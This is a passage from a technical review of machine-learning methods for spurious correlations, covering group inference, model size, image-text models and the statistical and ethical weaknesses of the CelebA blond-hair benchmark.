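Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when Kumar balanced the true groups in the same way. The gap makes sense because only 169 of the 462 flagged images were in a minority group. Drawing equally from the inferred groups raises the share of waterbirds on land in the training draws from about 1% to 13%, but raises the share of landbirds on water only from 4% to 9%. Accuracy on landbirds on water improved by only three points.

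The evidence is thin because it comes from one dataset, one random seed and one strength of blur, with no comparison with rival methods under the same conditions. The result may also have a simpler explanation than memorisation. Heavy blurring removes the details of a bird but leaves the colours of the background, so the network may switch to the class that usually appears with that background. In CelebA, blurring would remove facial detail but leave hair colour largely intact, so it might not flag the blond men.

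### Matching examples to a reference set

Jo and colleagues' method does not use the network's errors, so it copes better with wrong labels. They start with a reference set of validation images from the groups that need more weight, such as waterbirds on land. Then they use *optimal transport*, which finds the plan for moving one collection of points onto another that minimises the total distance moved. Here the points are images, and the distance between two images is the squared distance between their features in a pretrained network. The plan can only match images with the same label.

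The calculation gives each training image $i$ a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image counted for more. An image that resembles the reference set has a low $f_i$. Its weight in training is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-f_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-f_j/\tau}}$$

where a smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the closest matches. A landbird with the wrong label "waterbird" usually looks unlike the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets little weight. On CelebA, the average blond man ended up with 12.7 times the weight he would have in standard training, which gives blond men about 11% of the total.

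Worst-group accuracy held up much better than with group DRO as the share of wrong labels grew.

| Wrong training labels | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, optimal transport | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| Waterbirds, optimal transport | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |

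The researchers also tested coloured digits and CivilComments, where the method reached 71.0% with the original labels, about two points behind the best alternative. The method needs more supervision than the others described here. Its validation images must have correct class and group labels and include every group that is to get more weight, so it can't help with a shortcut that nobody has identified.

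### Choosing a model without group labels

Even when the groups are inferred for training, a developer still has to choose $T$, $\lambda_{\mathrm{up}}$, the learning rate and the stopping point. *Just Train Twice* reports that when these were chosen by average validation accuracy, its method's worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.1% to 40.6%, below the paper's own figure for standard training. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that the method did worse than standard training when they chose settings this way, with no group labels for either training or validation.

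A small labelled validation set may be enough. Just Train Twice still reached 82.2% on CelebA with only 993 labelled validation images. On Waterbirds, 119 images were enough, but accuracy dropped to 76.0% with half as many.

Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, tried to remove even this requirement. They split the validation set in two. They refitted the network's last layer on images from one half, using the $k$ with the highest loss and the $k$ with the lowest loss in each class. They divided each class in the other half into two "environments", using an algorithm that looks for groups in which the network's output relates differently to the label. They chose $k$ and the other settings to maximise accuracy in the environment where it was lowest.

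This gave a worst-group accuracy of 85.3% on CelebA and 88.4% on Waterbirds. Choosing the settings with true group labels gave 84.6% and 89.4%, so the inferred environments did about as well. They worked because the split partly separated the groups. On the datasets with strong shortcuts, a minority group's share of its class differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points. In the smaller class of CivilComments, the difference was only 0.8 points, and the researchers don't recommend the method for CivilComments or MultiNLI. A developer without group labels can't measure this difference, and so can't easily tell whether the split has separated the groups.

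Methods without group labels can have an advantage when there are several shortcuts. The UrbanCars dataset has two shortcuts, and the researchers treated only one as known. Last-layer retraining balanced on the known attribute had a worst-group accuracy of 79.6%, while the method with no group labels reached 82.1%. Balancing on one attribute may leave the other correlation in place, whereas a high loss can identify examples that break either shortcut.

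Other recent work still relies on labelled validation data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, divide the training images by how much closer each is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class. They then refit the last layer of each saved version of the network on group-balanced validation images before comparing the versions, because the one that looks best before refitting may not be best after it. The method's worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best competitor with the same access to labels.

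### A test with two validation examples per group

The benchmarks above have at least dozens of minority examples. Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study of April 2026 tested what happens with far fewer. They used five image datasets:

- artificial squares, with background brightness as the shortcut
- smiling faces from CelebA, with a watermark
- blond hair in CelebA, with gender
- tissue samples from two hospitals, with a difference in colour
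- ovarian follicles, with size.

For every dataset except the follicles, they kept only 800 training and 200 validation images, with 8 training and 2 validation examples in each minority group. They compared last-layer retraining and group DRO with three methods that use explanations of the network's decisions. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut. P-ClArC removes that direction, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, alters each image until the network's prediction changes. If a teacher judges that the true class hasn't changed, the method adds the altered image to the training set with its original label.

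In the version of the hair-colour task most like the original, half of the non-blond people and 2% of the blond people were men. Worst-group accuracy there was

- no correction, 40.6%
- last-layer retraining, 41.8%
- group DRO, 43.0%
- removing the shortcut direction, 55.8%
- penalising the shortcut direction, 66.1%
- counterfactual knowledge distillation, 67.9%.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation also had the best average over the groups in six of the nine tests. It needs no group labels, but it had a great deal of extra help from its teacher, a network trained on balanced data that stood in for a human expert. Last-layer retraining had to reuse images that the network had already fitted. It achieved the highest worst-group accuracy of all the methods (70.8%) on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group.

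Model selection is unreliable when a group has very few validation examples. With two examples, the group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that is right about 40% of the group will get both examples right 16% of the time. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is 97%. Real models make similar mistakes, so the true figure is lower, but searching over many models still favours those that score well by chance.

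This happened when Delzer and Bender removed the shortcut direction in the hair-colour task. Validation accuracy was highest at the first layer of the network, while test accuracy was highest at the sixth. On the follicles, the same method did better with inferred group labels (78.3% on average over the groups) than with the true ones (76.6%), but only because the search had selected a different model. Methods with many settings were affected most. Group DRO had only one setting to tune, and its results were more consistent.

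The study also shows that missing labels are hard to replace automatically. The tool, which sorts images by what the network responded to, recovered the groups almost perfectly for the artificial squares. For smiling faces, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the minority groups belonged there. For gender in the hair-colour task, it produced no usable groups. Delzer and Bender did not test Just Train Twice, but it would face the same selection problem, with two more settings to tune than standard training.

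## Whether the effect holds in larger and pretrained models

Developers without group labels can still choose how large a network to use, and most start from one pretrained on a large general dataset. The 2020 experiments, in which larger models did worse on the rarest group, offer little guidance on what size of pretrained network to choose, because they used a ResNet10 trained from scratch and a logistic regression on the fixed outputs of a ResNet-18.

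### Size under standard training

Pham and colleagues varied model size under standard training on four tasks: Waterbirds, MultiNLI, recognising blond hair in CelebA, and recognising lipstick in CelebA with earrings as the spurious attribute. They changed the depth of the ResNet and VGG image networks, the width of ResNet and MobileNet (a family designed for phones), and both the depth and width of BERT, a language model. The ResNet and BERT models started from either pretrained or random weights. They trained every model until it fitted all or nearly all of its training data.

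Larger models did not have higher worst-group error in any of these settings. Size made almost no difference for models trained from random weights. Larger pretrained models did steadily better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, and on Waterbirds a 152-layer ResNet had about 18% lower worst-group error than an 18-layer one. On both CelebA tasks, size made little difference even with pretraining.

These results don't contradict those of Sagawa and colleagues, who found that increasing model size did harm under the reweighted objective. Under standard training, even small models do badly on the worst group, so they have little accuracy on that group to lose when made larger.

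The benefit of size on Waterbirds is new, and it probably comes from better features. The larger models in the 2020 Waterbirds experiment had more capacity to memorise but no better features for describing the birds, whereas a larger pretrained model, ResNet-152, has more capacity and better features. This might also explain why size didn't help on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues found that ImageNet features were nearly sufficient for Waterbirds but much less so for hair colour, so better ImageNet features may help little on faces.

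Pham and colleagues advise using larger pretrained models when group labels are unavailable, which seems reasonable but is a weak remedy. They list worst-group accuracies under standard training of 39.5% on Waterbirds, 58.4% on CelebA and 67.5% on MultiNLI, which are 10 to 45 points below the published figures for group DRO.

### Size with balanced classes

LaBonte and colleagues tested whether class balancing changes the effect of model size. They fine-tuned six sizes of ConvNeXt-V2, a more recent image network, and five of BERT. All were pretrained, with 3.4 million to just over 100 million parameters. As in their balancing tests, they did not stop training early.

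With a suitable form of class balancing, larger models generally had higher worst-group accuracy. The gains were up to 12 points among models that fitted all their training data and up to 40 points among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable form of it, increasing model size either made no difference or lowered worst-group accuracy, most severely on CivilComments. Even with suitable balancing, worst-group accuracy on CivilComments fell slightly once BERT was large enough to fit every training comment.

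Part of the 40-point gain must come from larger models being better at language tasks in general. The smallest BERT, with 4.4 million parameters, is weak at any language task, and average accuracy also rose with size.

Which class-balancing method is suitable depends on the dataset. On CelebA, class subsampling was suitable, whereas class upsampling led to the collapse in accuracy described earlier. This resembles the 2020 finding that increasing model size helps after subsampling and hurts under reweighting, although here the researchers balanced only the classes.

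They also repeated the ResNet experiments of Pham and colleagues with balanced classes. On Waterbirds, increasing network size helped much more after balancing. On CelebA, balancing raised worst-group accuracy but didn't change the effect of size. ConvNeXt-V2 did improve with size on CelebA, so the type of network matters too.

| Training | Starting point | Dataset | Effect of size on the worst group | Source |
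|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | Random weights or fixed features | CelebA, Waterbirds | Harm | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Group subsampling | Random weights or fixed features | CelebA, Waterbirds | Benefit | Sagawa and colleagues |
| Standard | Random weights | CelebA, Waterbirds, MultiNLI | None | Pham and colleagues |
| Standard | Pretrained | Waterbirds, MultiNLI | Benefit | Pham and colleagues |
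| Standard | Pretrained | CelebA | None | Pham and colleagues |
| Suitable class balancing | Pretrained | CelebA, Waterbirds | Benefit | LaBonte and colleagues |
| Suitable class balancing | Pretrained | CivilComments | Slight harm once the model fits all its data | LaBonte and colleagues |
| No class balancing, or an unsuitable form | Pretrained | Datasets with unequal classes | None or harm | LaBonte and colleagues |

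The two later studies had different results on unbalanced Waterbirds, where only Pham and colleagues found that larger networks clearly helped. The studies used different optimisers and mostly different networks, which may explain this. More importantly, neither varied the size of pretrained networks under *group* reweighting, so they do not show whether the harm found in 2020 would occur in the networks developers now use.

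### Image-text models without task training

An image-text model such as CLIP learns from pictures and captions collected from the web. It has an image encoder $\phi_I$ and a text encoder $\phi_T$, which turn a picture and a phrase into lists of numbers that can be compared. To classify a picture $x$, a developer writes a phrase $t_c$ for each class, such as "a photo of a person with blonde hair", and picks the class whose phrase is most similar:

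$$f(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_I(x), \phi_T(t_c)\big)$$

This is *zero-shot* classification, because the model has not been trained on the task. Its training data doesn't include the skewed mix of groups in CelebA or Waterbirds, so any shortcut it uses must come from the web data it was trained on.

*Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists zero-shot results for three versions of CLIP and two similar models.

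| | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 41.4% | 68.5% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 31.9% | 83.7% | 73.4% | 81.2% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 35.4% | 80.6% | 69.7% | 81.6% |
| ALIGN | 50.3% | 72.0% | 77.2% | 81.8% |
| AltCLIP | 35.8% | 90.1% | 79.7% | 82.3% |

On CelebA, all five models have far better worst-group accuracy than the untuned networks given standard training on it. They do badly on Waterbirds even though they never trained on its artificial backgrounds, presumably because many photographs of ducks on the web show water.

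On Waterbirds, the larger of the two ViT models, ViT-L/14, has an average accuracy 15 points higher but a worst-group accuracy 9 points lower. This does not establish that size does harm, because results also vary between studies of the same network. *SegDebias* (2025) reports a worst-group accuracy of 45.3% for zero-shot CLIP with ViT-L/14, a difference of 13 points with no change in size, perhaps because the researchers worded the phrases differently. The choice of web data may matter as well. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured 51.3% for a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP trained on a public collection of captioned images.

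*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, of 194 public image-text models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were tested on CelebA, on UrbanCars (where both the background and a second object are spurious attributes) and on ordinary ImageNet classification. The table gives rank correlations between model size and accuracy, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly and 0 means no relationship.

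| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The correlation of 0.48 suggests that larger models do better on blond men, but larger models also tend to have more training data and other advantages. The effect of size is clearer in 11 sets of models that differ only in size. Across all 26 pairs within these sets, the larger model was on average 2.6 points better on ImageNet, but 0.56 points worse on the worst group in CelebA and 4.2 points worse on the worst group in UrbanCars.

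The drop on CelebA is too small to matter, since 0.56 points is one of the 180 photographs of blond men. The average drop on UrbanCars is bigger, but the results vary so much that it is a poor guide to what a larger model will do. In all five sets from the SigLIP and SigLIP 2 families, the largest model did worse than the smallest, by between 5 and 32 points. Among the other six sets, the largest model did 6 to 8 points better in four, equally well in one and 46 points worse in one.

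Breaking down the UrbanCars results gives better evidence about shortcuts. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.52 with model size when the background and the second object both matched the type of car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at using context, which helps when the context matches the car. The correlation between accuracy and the amount of training data was about the same in both cases (0.53 and 0.54).

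They also argue that carefully filtered training data makes models more robust. Models trained on one filtered dataset of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group in UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but the models also differed in design. On CelebA's hair-colour task, the same two datasets gave 78.0% and 77.7%, so the advantage doesn't extend to that task.

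### After training on the task

Developers often adapt an image-text model by training a new classifier on its features. Zaazou and Thomas did this on Waterbirds, but first trained the image encoder further in an effort to make its features ignore backgrounds. They pasted each bird onto many random backgrounds, averaged the features, and trained the encoder to produce that average for the bird on any background. A linear classifier trained on the new features had a worst-group accuracy above 90%, even when its training data showed waterbirds only on water and landbirds only on land.

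The extra stage is close to data balancing, though, because it breaks the link between birds and backgrounds before the classifier is trained. It also drew on the same bird and background collections used to make Waterbirds. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the value of suitable data than about pretrained models in general.

Their measurements before this stage suggest that size doesn't change how these models store backgrounds. They compared the features of a composite picture with the sum of the features of its object and its background. The average similarity was 0.82 for a ViT-B version of CLIP and 0.81 for the larger ViT-L version. For SigLIP 2, it was 0.91 and 0.90. Networks trained on ImageNet labels scored between 0.72 and 0.75 at these sizes. Image-text models of either size therefore keep a lot of background information, which a new classifier can use as a shortcut.

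### Models that answer questions about images

Chatbots that accept images combine an image encoder with a large language model. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked one of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, whether the people in CelebA photographs had blond hair. It was right about

- blond women, 98.3%
- blond men, 96.6%
- non-blond men, 81.7%
- non-blond women, 74.8%.

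The worst group is now non-blond women, while blond men are close to the best. Most of the errors seem to arise because Qwen2-VL labels hair as blond more readily than CelebA's annotators did, and Hosseini and colleagues point out that many of the disputed cases are ambiguous to people too. Some of the old association between women and blond hair remains, since the model called non-blond women blond more often than it did non-blond men.

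The shortcut is much easier to see on Waterbirds. The prompt listed the kinds of bird that count as waterbirds, so the models didn't have to infer the definition.

| | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Landbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (7 billion) | 94.6% | 81.4% | 64.0% | 96.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 (7 billion) | 59.3% | 13.2% | 77.4% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (11 billion) | 94.3% | 79.9% | 39.0% | 70.9% |

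All three models were less accurate when the background didn't match the bird. The largest had a lower worst-group accuracy than Qwen2-VL, but the three models were trained differently, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. Hosseini and colleagues also warn that the pasted images may cause such models to make errors for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

They therefore looked for shortcuts in ordinary photographs. GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time when a typical companion object was present and 67.6% when it was absent. This 20.4-point gap comes partly from the method, which tries many companion objects and keeps the one with the largest gap. Choosing the largest gap from random rankings of the pictures gave 10.6 points, so selection could account for roughly half of the gap.

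*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 such models on 124 spurious patterns from real images and found that even the best models of the time often relied on them. Fine-tuning on artificial examples helped with patterns not in the fine-tuning data but lowered overall performance. None of these experiments covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Language models of different sizes

Language models allow cleaner comparisons because developers release the same model in several sizes. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern. These were the accuracies on one instruction-following task, using a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers:

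| | 3 billion | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% spurious | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| 90% spurious | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |

The largest model was the most accurate in both cases, but it lost the most accuracy when the spurious pattern became common. The losses were small (1.6, 3.2 and 4.2 points), and the ranking changed with the training method. When the models were trained to imitate example answers from the 90% data, the 70-billion-parameter model did worst, with 31.4% compared with 33.8% for the smallest. These are overall accuracies, so the differences in rare groups could be larger.

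*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examines accidental habits in three Tülu 3 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, that were fine-tuned on the same examples. The models had learned, for instance, to give short answers in Malay and Indonesian, and to use a particular format for maths problems that came with a character's backstory. All three models had learned such habits. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

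*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. The models were meant to judge answers about images but could often do well using the text alone. Larger models were more accurate overall, but versions with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters all did poorly in a hard test on data from another source. Adjusting the weights of examples during training raised accuracy on unfamiliar data by an average of 6.4, 6.8 and 10.4 points respectively. The largest model gained most from this reweighting, the opposite of the 2020 result for group weights.

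### Whether these models are overparameterised

The memorisation account applies to models that can fit every training example, but many current models don't fit them all. The largest BERT model that LaBonte and colleagues tested has about 500 times as many parameters as MultiNLI has training pairs. It never reached zero training error, so it isn't overparameterised for that task by the definition used in this report.

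The model still came close enough to fitting the entire dataset for memorisation to matter. Its average training loss was roughly 0.01, and a wrong answer adds a loss of at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so at most about 1.4% of its training answers were wrong, or around 3,000 of the 206,175 pairs. The two rarest groups contain about 3,500 pairs in total, so the model must have fitted some of these and could have fitted nearly all of them. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a model fits the rare examples than whether it fits the entire dataset.

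The term "overparameterised" hardly applies to a zero-shot model, because it has no training examples for the task. The web samples it was trained on can also outnumber its parameters. In the survey by Sarridis and colleagues, the largest dataset has 12.8 billion samples and the largest model has 3.6 billion parameters.

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) freezes CLIP and trains only a linear classifier, with less than 0.01% of the model's parameters. This classifier has little capacity to memorise CelebA's blond men, so giving rare groups more weight should still have an effect, as it does in last-layer retraining. Fine-tuning the whole network on a few thousand pictures recreates the overparameterised setting studied in 2020, however large the pretraining dataset.

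## How well the CelebA hair-colour task tests a remedy

Researchers have judged most remedies for spurious correlations partly by model accuracy on CelebA's blond men. Small flaws in the task matter a good deal when ranking methods that all score above 80%, though they hardly affect a comparison between a model that scores 45% and one that scores 88%.

### Only 180 photographs

The official test split contains 19,962 images, and *ExMap* (2024) confirms that only 180 of them show blond men. If we treat these as a random sample of such photographs, an accuracy of $p$ measured on $n$ of them has a standard error of

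$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{180}} \approx 0.024$$

At 88% accuracy, the 95% interval therefore runs from about 83% to 93%.

Each photograph changes a method's score by 0.56 percentage points. In the comparison by Luo and colleagues, group DRO scores 88.9%, a contrastive-learning method called CnC 88.8% and last-layer retraining 88.3%, so the first and third differ by about one photograph. Compared with group DRO, Luo and colleagues' own method, at 85.7%, got about 6 fewer photographs right, Just Train Twice about 14 fewer and standard training about 80 fewer.

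If two methods scored around 88% on separate samples of this size, the difference between them would have a 95% margin of error of nearly 7 points. Researchers test them on the same photographs, which usually makes the comparison more precise, but how much more depends on how often the methods disagree, and the two accuracies alone don't show that. Suppose one method gets 6 photographs right that the other gets wrong, and the reverse never happens. If the methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only 3% of the time. If instead one method were right on 18 photographs that the other got wrong, and the reverse happened on 12, the gap would still be 6 photographs, but equally good methods would produce a gap at least that large about 36% of the time.

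The error bars in these papers don't include the uncertainty that comes from the choice of test photographs, which more training runs wouldn't reduce. Luo and colleagues give standard deviations over three training runs, and those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues reflect the shuffling of the data, the subsampling and the random starting weights of the last layer.

The 180 photographs also aren't independent. According to *Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018), the test set shows 1,000 people, with about 20 images of each. If the 180 photographs showed 60 blond men three times each, and the results for the same man had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 2.4 to 3.4 points. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) also reports that the same picture often appears several times with a different crop or contrast.

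The three official splits contain 1,749 photographs of blond men in total. A researcher could use each one as a test image once by rotating the splits, with each person's photographs kept together. This larger test would reduce the standard error at 88% accuracy to about 0.8 points, ignoring the repeated faces. But it would require training several networks per method, and the results would not be directly comparable with the published ones.

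Some published results aren't comparable because the training sets differ. *HSFM* (2026) uses a CelebA training set with 11,841 non-blond men instead of 66,874, so that the blond and non-blond classes are balanced. It takes this version from an earlier method, apparently *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024). Luo and colleagues list that method's score beside those of methods trained on the full set.

### Who counts as a blond man

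A photograph enters the group of blond men only if it is labelled both "blond" and "male", so errors in either label can change the group. CelebA's creators wrote that a professional labelling company assigned the attributes, but they didn't describe how.

The best evidence on the hair label comes from Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*. They had two people independently label 1,000 of the images, and the labellers disagreed about blond hair on 101. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in CelebA and compared the original labels. In 112 pairs, one copy was labelled "blond" and the other was not. The 5,068 pairs had 1,606 "blond" labels in total, so the other copy's label contradicted about 7% of them.

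Other studies give more alarming figures, but these are less informative about this task because they count an error in any of the attributes considered, and labelling some of those, such as "pointy nose", is close to guesswork. *Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) estimates that 15% of CelebA images have a labelling error, and *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) puts the share at a third or more. Wu and colleagues estimated error rates for individual attributes, but only for the 12 that their two annotators had labelled consistently, which excluded blond hair.

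Labelling errors that are rare overall can still make up much of a small group. The test set has 7,535 non-blond men. If the labellers had wrongly called 0.5% of them blond, about 38 of the 180 photographs labelled as blond men would be errors. A model that judged everyone's hair colour correctly would then score only 79% on that group.

The labels are probably better than that. In the test by Hosseini and colleagues, Qwen2-VL classified as blond 96.6% of the men labelled blond but only 18% of the men labelled non-blond. If a tenth of the men labelled blond had been ordinary non-blond men, the first figure could have been at most about 92%. Obvious mistakes must therefore make up less than a tenth of the blond labels for men, and most of the doubtful cases are probably borderline shades such as sandy or light brown.

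Borderline shades cause a different problem, because the right answer depends on where the labellers drew the line. Nobody has established that they drew it in the same place for men and women. If they were less likely to call the same shade blond on a man, a model that used gender to classify borderline shades would match their labels more often. A remedy that stopped the model from using gender could then lower its test accuracy, even though its predictions would be more consistent than the labels.

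### The "male" label

The gender label is more consistent than the hair label. The two annotators disagreed about it in 23 of the 1,000 images, and it differed in 12 of the 5,068 duplicate pairs. When Wu and colleagues checked a sample of about 500 images for each gender label, they judged 4.2% of the "male" labels wrong and 0.18% of the others.

Even 4.2% could matter a great deal here. At that rate, about 324 of the 7,715 people labelled male in the test set would have looked like women to the annotators. About 20% of the women in the test set are blond. If the same were true of these 324, they would include about 66 blond women, more than a third of the supposed blond men. Models under standard training are much more accurate on blond women, so these photographs would raise the baseline score and make remedies look less useful than they are.

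That estimate may well be too high. If errors occurred independently at this rate, the duplicate pairs should have contained nearly 200 contradictions instead of 12. Either the errors are rarer than the sample of 500 suggested, or the labellers tended to make the same mistake on both copies. The women they mislabelled as men may also have had short or dark hair more often than most women. Someone could settle this by looking through 180 photographs.

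Whatever its error rate, CelebA's gender label records how a stranger saw the person in the photograph. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) notes that the documentation gives little information about who assigned the label or how they handled unclear cases, and states that its own findings therefore don't concern the gender identity of the people pictured or non-binary identities. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA is limited in the same way, because it measures how well a model classifies people whom labellers saw as blond men and can't show how it treats people who fit neither gender category.

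### What a higher score shows

Blond people are the rarer class, so a remedy can raise accuracy on blond men just by making a model predict "blond" more often, as class balancing does, without weakening the association between gender and hair colour. A fair test of a method meant to remove the shortcut would therefore compare it with class balancing as well as with standard training.

*HSFM* also includes a version of the task that better separates the shortcut from class imbalance. Its training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men and 100 people in each of the other two groups. The classes are equal in size, and gender predicts hair colour 98% of the time, so low accuracy on the rare groups is much more likely to come from the shortcut. But the test set has only 100 images per group, which raises the standard error at 88% accuracy to 3.2 points.

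Blond men may also be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to their faces. *Decompose-and-Compose* reports that 46% of blond people in CelebA have wavy hair, compared with 29% of the rest. The researchers also judged by eye that short hair is less often blond. CelebA has no label for hair length, so balancing the data on it would require further annotation. A man with short, straight blond hair fits neither pattern, and less of his hair is visible in the image.

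Gender doesn't explain every failure among blond people either. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) found that a model's predictions were also uncertain for blond women playing sports, with an average confidence of 50%. The usual four groups don't separate these women from the rest of the 2,480 blond women in the test set.

In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden factors by comparing the parts of an image a network used to recognise blond hair with the parts it used to recognise gender. Their overlap score is 1 when the two attention maps are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. It was 0.72 for blond hair and 0.65 for wavy hair, although the two attributes have about the same correlation with gender. They then retrained the networks on subsets of CelebA in which the correlation with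 gender ranged from $-0.5$ to $-0.1$. As the correlation weakened, the overlap fell for wavy hair but didn't change for blond hair.

Serianni and colleagues suggest that some unlabelled factor links blond hair to gender, and that methods which rebalance the data "might struggle" as a result. Such a factor is plausible, and hair length is an obvious candidate. But group subsampling and last-layer retraining have produced large gains in accuracy on this task, which fits poorly with the second suggestion. As they acknowledge, an attention map shows only which parts of an image a network uses, so it could not distinguish a network that used the colour of the eyebrows from one that used their shape. Their experiment also never removed the correlation completely.

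### Whether benchmarks agree

If CelebA measures how well a method deals with spurious correlations in general, methods that do well on it should also do well on similar datasets. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, checked this with published results for 22 methods. Worst-group accuracies on CelebA and Waterbirds were only mildly correlated. Those on Waterbirds and NICO++, a set of everyday objects in settings such as grass or water, were negatively correlated. The best method on Waterbirds, last-layer retraining, was the second worst on NICO++.

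Bell and colleagues propose three criteria for a valid benchmark:

- Standard training should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
- Different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- The benchmark should agree most with the benchmarks that resemble it.

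The third criterion requires a measure of resemblance. They train one model in the standard way and another with group reweighting, then compare how much probability each gives to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \log \frac{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{correct labels in the worst group} \mid \text{standard model})}$$

A high $K$ means that the shortcut accounts for much of the task's difficulty. For each benchmark, they plot its agreement with the others against the difference in $K$. A benchmark has higher "convergent validity" if its agreement falls more steeply as the difference grows.

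| | Spread across groups | Spread across methods | $K$ | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 31.5 | 22.9 | 1.35 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | 8.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

CelebA meets all three criteria and has the highest $K$ of any benchmark they examined. MultiNLI fails the third. Its negative $K$ means that reweighting slightly reduced the model's worst-group performance, much as Sagawa and colleagues found in 2019.

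The criteria are easier to meet than they look. CelebA's spread of 13.9 points across methods is far larger than the sampling error, so it clearly separates good methods from bad ones. But a few methods that fail badly can produce a large spread even if all the others are tied, and Bell and colleagues warn that outliers affect this measure. Each convergent validity figure comes from comparing a benchmark with a handful of others. Including Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds that the researchers made with urban and rural backgrounds, probably also raises the Waterbirds figure, because the two have the same $K$ and are almost certain to agree.

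Bell and colleagues advise developers to compute $K$ for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. For CelebA, that benchmark is CheXpert, and its best method scored 87.4% on CelebA. Group DRO, the best method on average over all the benchmarks, scored 87.2%, and resampling, the best over the valid ones, scored 85.4%. These scores fall short of 87.4% by less than one photograph and about four photographs, which is too little for CelebA to show whether the advice works.

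Despite CelebA's good results, Bell and colleagues state their "firm view" that researchers should stop using it as a benchmark. Their objection is ethical, so better measurements wouldn't answer it. The task links hair colour to a binary gender that an outside annotator assigned, and they argue that this reinforces ideas about gender that could harm non-binary and gender-nonconforming people. They point out that a model trained on the task can only answer "blond" or "not blond". The harm they describe would therefore come from how researchers set up and discuss the task.

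### The case for keeping the task

CelebA's strongest advantage over Waterbirds is that its images are real photographs. Researchers didn't create the association between gender and hair colour, and it comes with the complications of real data, such as unequal classes and related attributes that nobody labelled. These complications make the results harder to interpret, but developers will face them in other datasets too. CelebA is also large enough to show what happens when a network trains on over 160,000 images, of which only 1,387 are in the rarest group.

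Researchers also know what the shortcut is, so they can check whether a method that infers groups has found the right ones. They have used the same task since 2019, which gives a new method dozens of results to compare with. Those shared results showed how much tuning can improve standard training, which would have been hard to notice if every paper had used its own dataset. CelebA has these advantages even if it doesn't rank the best methods correctly, and a comparison with other datasets could rank them better.

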